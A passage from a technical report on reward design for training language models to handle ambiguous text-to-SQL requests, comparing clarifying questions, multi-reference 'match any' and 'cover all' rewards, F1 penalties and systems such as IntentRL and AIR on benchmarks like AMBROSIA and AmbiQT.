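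Other rewards assess questions differently. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards the final answer and also rewards each question, based on how much the exchange changes the probability that a frozen model gives to the gold answer. A simulated user that leaked the answer would probably produce a very high reward, so this method needs one that is careful not to. For software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives equal weight to four properties of a set of questions: whether they avoid asking for what the request already says, whether they are specific to the task, whether a user could answer them, and whether they seek information that affects success. The third property discourages questions that nobody can answer, which leave the model guessing.

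### The cost of unproductive questions

Even after training, more than two-thirds of the AmbiTab asker's questions resolved nothing new. Each such question takes up a real user's time, and the success rate doesn't account for that time.

The asker's instructions matter more here than its training did. The default prompt tells it to list every term that might be unclear and work through the list. A plainer prompt, which only tells it to ask about unclear parts of the request, raised the untrained asker's precision from 28.7% to 65.9%, but lowered recall from 69.9% to 61.3% and success from 52.2% to 49.5%. Many users would probably accept a slightly lower success rate in return for far fewer pointless questions.

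But some questions that earn no credit may be reasonable. The matcher recognizes only recorded ambiguities, and each AmbiTab-Ambrosia request has just one. If a user asks for cheap films and the dataset records only an ambiguity about genre, a question about what "cheap" means lowers precision. An asker rewarded for precision then learns to avoid such questions, even though the gold query depends on one particular meaning of "cheap". A developer should have people review a sample of the uncredited questions before using precision as a reward.

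Untrained models can also ask at the wrong times. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, a model that chose whether to ask did so in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question, and didn't ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% when it never asked.

One remedy is to limit the number of questions. *BIRD-INTERACT* allows one for each annotated ambiguity plus a few extra, three by default, to represent the user's patience. Hu and colleagues also estimate the user's effort, by adding a tenth of the tokens that the simulated user reads to the number it writes. With o4-mini asking the questions on ARCS, the results were:

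| Form of clarification | Success | User effort |
|---|---|---|
| At most one question | 31.5% | 20 |
| At most three questions | 39.6% | 27 |
| At most five questions | 39.9% | 31 |
| No limit | 43.7% | 34 |
| Multiple-choice options and value sliders | 42.4% | 18 |

In the last row, the model lists the ambiguities it has found and the user picks a reading for each one. This takes about half the effort of an unlimited conversation and achieves nearly the same success. Participants in a small user study also found it less demanding and less frustrating than conversation. The format still depends on the model listing the right ambiguities. GPT-5 at its default setting found all the recorded ones in 59.2% of tasks, but every time it also listed something the annotators hadn't recorded, which the user would have to consider.

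## Rewarding answers to several readings

Clarifying questions take up a user's time, and some systems have no user to ask. A developer can instead leave the request unclear and compare the model's response with a query for each recorded reading. This multi-reference reward has two main forms. Under "match any", the model writes one query and earns full credit if that query answers any recorded reading. Under "cover all", the model may write several queries and earns full credit only if together they answer every recorded reading.

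### Match any: one query, any reading

For a model's query p and gold queries a₁ to aₙ, one per recorded reading, the reward is:

R(p) = 1 if p returns the same result as at least one of the gold queries, and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier group of eight attempts at the film request, seven now earn 1 and one earns 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125), or about 0.33, which changes the advantages as follows:

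| Attempts | Annotator's query only | Match any |
|---|---|---|
| 4 apply the budget to both genres | +1.00 | +0.38 |
| 3 apply the budget to thrillers only | −1.00 | +0.38 |
| 1 ignores genre | −1.00 | −2.65 |

The update no longer penalizes the valid alternatives, and all the downward pressure falls on the wrong query.

However, the reward does not encourage the model to mention that it chose a reading. The expected reward is the probability that the query fits some recorded reading, so a model that always applies the budget to both genres scores as well as one that varies its reading. If all eight attempts are valid, every advantage is 0, so a preference the model had before training can remain unchanged.

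That preference can be very strong. Saparina and Lapata took ten separate answers per question from Qwen3 4B, a small open model, without telling it to look for ambiguity. On AMBROSIA's ambiguous test questions, the ten answers never included every recorded reading of a question. Training such a model with "match any" would probably produce a system that almost always picks the same reading, and a user who meant another would get the wrong films without warning.

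### Cover all: several queries, each with its meaning

IntentRL, which Saparina and Lapata trained, writes up to five pairs in one response. Each pair contains an interpretation in plain language and a query meant to implement it. The model writes the pairs one after another, so it can take the earlier ones into account when it looks for another reading.

For scoring, let P be the set of the model's answers and A the set of gold answers. A program compares every answer with every gold answer and sets the similarity to 1 if their results match and 0 otherwise. It then matches the two sets one to one, using the matching M* with the highest total similarity. This prevents the model from earning credit twice for one reading written in two ways. The reward depends on how many gold answers the request has:

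- More than one: recall = (1/|A|) Σ sim(pᵢ, aⱼ), summed over the pairs in M*
- Exactly one: precision = (1/|P|) Σ sim(pᵢ, aⱼ), summed over the pairs in M*

The table applies both formulas to the film request. The last column uses the rewording that limits the budget to thrillers.

| Queries in the response | Original request (recall) | Reworded request (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for both genres | 0.5 | 0 |
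| Budget for thrillers only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both of these | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both of these, plus one that ignores genre | 1 | 0.33 |
| Only the one that ignores genre | 0 | 0 |

The extra wrong query does not lower the reward on the original request. Only training requests with a single gold answer discourage such extras.

Suppose two of eight responses to the original request list both readings, five give only one, and one is wrong. Their rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 produce advantages of +1.46, −0.21 and −1.88 respectively. Training now favours listing both readings over choosing either one.

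This depends on at least one response listing both readings. If seven responses give a single reading and one is wrong, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, the same as under "match any". Before training, Qwen3 4B covered every reading for only 3.8% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous test questions, even when the prompt asked for every reading. Saparina and Lapata generated 16 responses per request during training. If the 3.8% rate applied equally to every request, about 46% of these groups of 16 would contain a response with full coverage. The real share is probably lower, because such responses tend to occur on the easier requests.

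### What IntentRL achieved

Saparina and Lapata trained the model on about 3,400 AMBROSIA questions with a variant of GRPO, and compared the result with prompting and ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. Full coverage is the share of ambiguous questions for which a response answers every recorded reading. None of the systems in this table was trained on AmbiQT.

| Method | AMBROSIA recall | AMBROSIA precision | AMBROSIA full coverage | AmbiQT full coverage |
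|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 22.5% | 30.8% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Fine-tuning on interpretations and queries | 68.5% | 75.6% | 58.8% | 9.1% |
| Fine-tuning on queries only | 72.7% | 75.1% | 66.4% | 21.9% |
| IntentRL | 82.4% | 77.5% | 74.1% | 49.1% |

The fairer comparison is with fine-tuning on queries only, because IntentRL's reward doesn't use recorded interpretations either. In that comparison, IntentRL leads by 7.7 points in full coverage on AMBROSIA, or ten of the 131 ambiguous questions. The 27-point lead on AmbiQT is much stronger evidence, since that test has 1,954 questions. But many of AmbiQT's alternatives are duplicate columns or tables, so AmbiQT is a weaker measure of how well a model finds different meanings.

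A much larger prompted model, with 235 billion parameters, reached 38.2% full coverage on AmbiQT but only 18.3% on AMBROSIA. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached 16.0% on AMBROSIA at its highest reasoning setting. Training clearly helps on AMBROSIA, though some of the gain may come from learning the dataset's conventions, such as which columns to return.

The balance of the training data mattered as much as the reward. AMBROSIA's training questions are mostly unambiguous, so Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they outnumbered the others three to one. Without this step, but with the same reward formulas, full coverage fell from 74.1% to 9.2% and precision on ambiguous questions rose to 85.0%. A developer who adds extra references to a small part of a large single-reference dataset could easily end up with a model that still gives one answer.

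The experiments don't include the same model trained by reinforcement learning with a single gold query per ambiguous question, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from the extra references and how much from reinforcement learning itself. The written interpretations contribute little to coverage, since a version of IntentRL that wrote only queries had the same recall, 82.4%, and slightly lower full coverage, 71.8%.

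IntentRL was worse at limiting extra answers outside SQL. Saparina and Lapata trained a separate model on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. For example, "What is his name?" is ambiguous if the passage mentions both a husband and a son. On unambiguous questions, this model included the right answer 90.9% of the time, but only 40.7% of its answers were right. Prompting alone scored 40.6%, so the precision reward had almost no effect on over-answering.

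In SQL, the same reward raised precision on unambiguous questions from 18.8% to 74.7%. Saparina and Lapata suggest that models learn more easily from scores based on running the queries than from scores based on word overlap, which were used for the conversational answers.

### Five answers to the film request

The published examples include IntentRL's response to a version of the film request. The table lists shortened versions of that response's interpretations and shows what each condition would return from the small film table used throughout this report.

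| Interpretation | Condition in the query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Horror films and thriller films that have a 20M budget | Horror OR thriller AND budget | A, B, C |
| 2. Films in both genres at once, with that budget | Horror AND thriller AND budget | None |
| 3. Horror and thriller films with that budget, combined | (Horror OR thriller) AND budget | A, C |
| 4. Films that are either horror or thriller and have that budget | Horror OR thriller AND budget | A, B, C |
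| 5. Horror and thriller films with that budget, titles only | Horror or thriller, AND budget | A, C |

The response includes both gold results, so its recall is 1. But none of the interpretations limits the budget to the thrillers, and the model's reasoning applies it to both genres. The first and fourth queries seem to produce the thrillers-only reading by accident, because the model left out the parentheses. The reward doesn't reflect this mismatch because it is computed only from the queries' results. A user who chose the first answer for its description could be surprised to find film B, the cheap horror film, in the list.

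Saparina and Lapata had three people judge each of 92 pairs of interpretations and queries from 30 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions. In 91.7% of the judgments, the interpretation was compatible with its query. However, an interpretation as ambiguous as the request can be compatible with either query. A stricter reward could have another model write a query from the interpretation alone, and give credit only if that query returned the same result as the original query.

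Extra results also seem common beyond this example. Yin and colleagues ran IntentRL on all 440 AMBROSIA test questions and counted an average of 2.99 distinct results per question. On 336 questions, it returned more results than there were recorded readings. Only 131 questions are ambiguous, so at least 205 of the 336 are unambiguous. If each distinct result counted once, precision on unambiguous questions could be at most about 67%, but Saparina and Lapata report 74.7%. The two teams must have run or scored the model differently.

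### Charging for extra answers

*A²Search* (2025), which trains models to answer questions that may have several correct answers, uses one formula for every question. A response in the wrong format earns 0, and a valid response that matches no reference earns 0.1. Otherwise, the reward is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × hits / (predictions + references)

Here hits is the number of references that the response matches. The film request has two references, which gives:

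| Queries in the response | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Both readings | 1 | 1 |
| Both readings and one wrong query | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both readings and three wrong queries | 1 | 0.57 |

F1 penalizes extra answers, but it also ranks a response that silently picks one reading above a response that covers both readings and adds three wrong answers. Many users would prefer the longer response if they could see what each answer meant. F2, a variant that gives recall more weight, reverses the ranking, with 0.56 for the single reading and 0.77 for the longer list.

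Yin and colleagues give a reason to favour recall. A missed ambiguity can leave the user with a wrong answer and no warning, while a false alarm adds one exchange. But if false alarms are frequent, users may stop reading the alternatives, so a developer should measure both kinds of error.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) instead has the model give a fixed number of answers, K, and rewards it for how many belong to the valid set. A separate format reward discourages repeated answers. With K = 1, the main reward is the same as "match any". With K = 2, the model can cover both readings of the film request without adding a wrong query. But it must also give two answers to a request with only one reading, and it gets credit if either is right. This reward can therefore teach a model to explore alternatives, but not when to stop adding answers.

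### Finding alternatives without a coverage reward

A system can also look for other readings when it answers, without rewards for covering them. Bhaskar and colleagues introduced an early method, LogicalBeam, along with AmbiQT. Standard beam search keeps the most probable partial queries as it writes, but the final candidates often differ only in trivial ways. Keeping more partial queries made this worse, because the added candidates were further variants of the model's most probable query.

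LogicalBeam first writes a template, a query with the table and column names left blank. It then creates up to four more templates by adding or removing one join or one selected column. When it fills in the templates, it considers alternatives only for the table and column names. On questions with two similar column names, its five outputs included both gold queries 28.0% of the time, compared with 11.7% for beam search on a similar model. When the ambiguity was whether to join another table, the figures were 59.4% and 27.8%.

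LogicalBeam needs only one gold query per training question. It should suit the request for films from 2019, where the readings use different year columns. But the two readings of the other film request use the same tables and columns, and LogicalBeam has no step designed to find both.

In *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) look for a request's different readings before writing any SQL. One model lists the readings it finds in plain language, a second adds any that are missing, and a third turns each into a query. Only the second model needs special training. Its training examples come from a program that runs the queries for the first model's readings and checks which gold results are missing. The readings that correspond to those missing results become the target output.

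On AmbiQT, the added readings raised full coverage from 26.0% to 53.2%. On AMBROSIA, whose ambiguities the model hadn't seen in training, they raised it only from 16.9% to 18.8%. The second model can't delete a far-fetched reading that the first one proposed, but Saparina and Lapata think users can ignore irrelevant readings. When they asked the first model to correct its own list, it removed valid readings, and full coverage fell to 13.9% on AmbiQT and 5.9% on AMBROSIA.

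AIR, the later system by Yin and colleagues, can reject a reading it rates as implausible. Its first prompt produces the most likely reading and a confidence from 0 to 1 that no other reading is reasonable. The system looks for an alternative only if that confidence is below 0.95, and it discards any alternative whose own confidence is below 0.5. It can repeat the search until it has five readings.

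Yin and colleagues varied the minimum confidence for an alternative and measured the effect on all 440 AMBROSIA questions, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Minimum confidence | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.7% | 70.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 70.7% |
| 0.75 | 81.7% | 75.9% |
| 1 | 72.2% | 86.2% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the system rejects many poor alternatives and loses very few good ones. This was measured on the same questions as the paper's main results, so a developer should choose the threshold on separate data. The measures also give partial credit, so they aren't directly comparable with IntentRL's original scores.

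IntentRL had higher recall than AIR when both could see the database's contents (85.4% against 81.8%), but lower recall when they saw only the schema (69.1% against 75.7%). Yin and colleagues suggest that IntentRL learned shortcuts that depend on the data. AIR takes about 40 seconds per question, more than half of it spent looking for alternatives. That is slow for a live system but acceptable for finding extra references before training.

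### Where the extra references come from

Saparina and Lapata point out that annotator disagreement can produce several gold answers. Collecting them this way takes little extra work if a dataset already keeps every annotator's answer, but it often misses less common readings. If 70% of annotators choose one reading and 30% the other, three annotators will record both only 63% of the time. With a 95/5 split, this falls to 14%. Disagreement can also come from a mistake, and the audits of BIRD suggest that mistakes are common, so somebody has to check each additional answer.

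Experts can write out the readings deliberately, as they did for AMBROSIA and ARCS, but this takes far more time per question. Models can propose readings more quickly. Saparina and Lapata generated about 5,000 training examples from Spider by giving a column or table two new names and rewording the question once for each. They kept an example only if a separate model could write a correct query for both rewordings within five attempts. This checks that each rewording expresses its query clearly, but the method produces only ambiguities that the researchers introduced and can't find those already in a dataset.

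*A²Search* automatically finds alternative answers to existing questions and adds them. AIR could do something similar for SQL, although it misses some readings. For example, one AMBROSIA question is about the experience required for the best-paid open position. The database lists minimum and preferred years, and the dataset records three readings: the minimum, the preferred number, and both. AIR returned only the minimum.

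### When a reading is missing from the list

If the annotators had recorded only the minimum, as AIR did, IntentRL's training would treat the question as unambiguous and reward precision. A response with all three readings would earn 0.33, while one with only the minimum would earn 1. The missing references would therefore train the model to give a single reading of an ambiguous question.

The effect is milder if the list contains two of the three readings. A response with all three then has a recall of 1, the same as if it had left out the unrecorded one. Its F1 score falls to 0.8, because F1 counts the unrecorded reading as a mistake. Recall doesn't penalize answers missing from the list, whether they are wrong or are valid readings that no annotator recorded. A developer should know how complete the reference lists are before penalizing extra answers.

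Under "match any", leaving one valid reading off an otherwise good list can do serious harm. In the group of eight attempts, the only query that matched no reference had an advantage of −2.65. If that query implements a valid reading missing from the list, training penalizes it much more heavily than a single-reference reward would have, because it is the only failure in the group. Reviewers should therefore start with answers that fail alone in an otherwise successful group. Many will be wrong, but the valid ones are penalized most heavily for the omission.

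### Keeping far-fetched readings off the list

A far-fetched reading can earn credit reliably only if its query becomes a reference. Running the queries won't prevent this, because it shows whether their results differ, not whether the readings are reasonable. IntentRL's reading of the film request as films in both genres at once returns an empty result, which differs from the results of both recorded readings. A program that kept every query with a distinct result would therefore accept this one as a reference.

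A confidence threshold like AIR's can remove some of these proposals, but a model can be confident in a reading that the wording rules out, as AIR was with the reworded film request. It is safer to show people the request and the proposed reading, without saying which model or annotator wrote the reading, and ask whether someone making the request could reasonably mean that. They should also see the query's result, because a vague description can sound reasonable even when the query does something else.

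Reviewers will still disagree about some proposals. The developer can exclude these from both the references and the count of wrong answers, so that including one doesn't change a response's score. For example, a response to the film request that contains both recorded readings and one disputed query still has an F1 score of 1.
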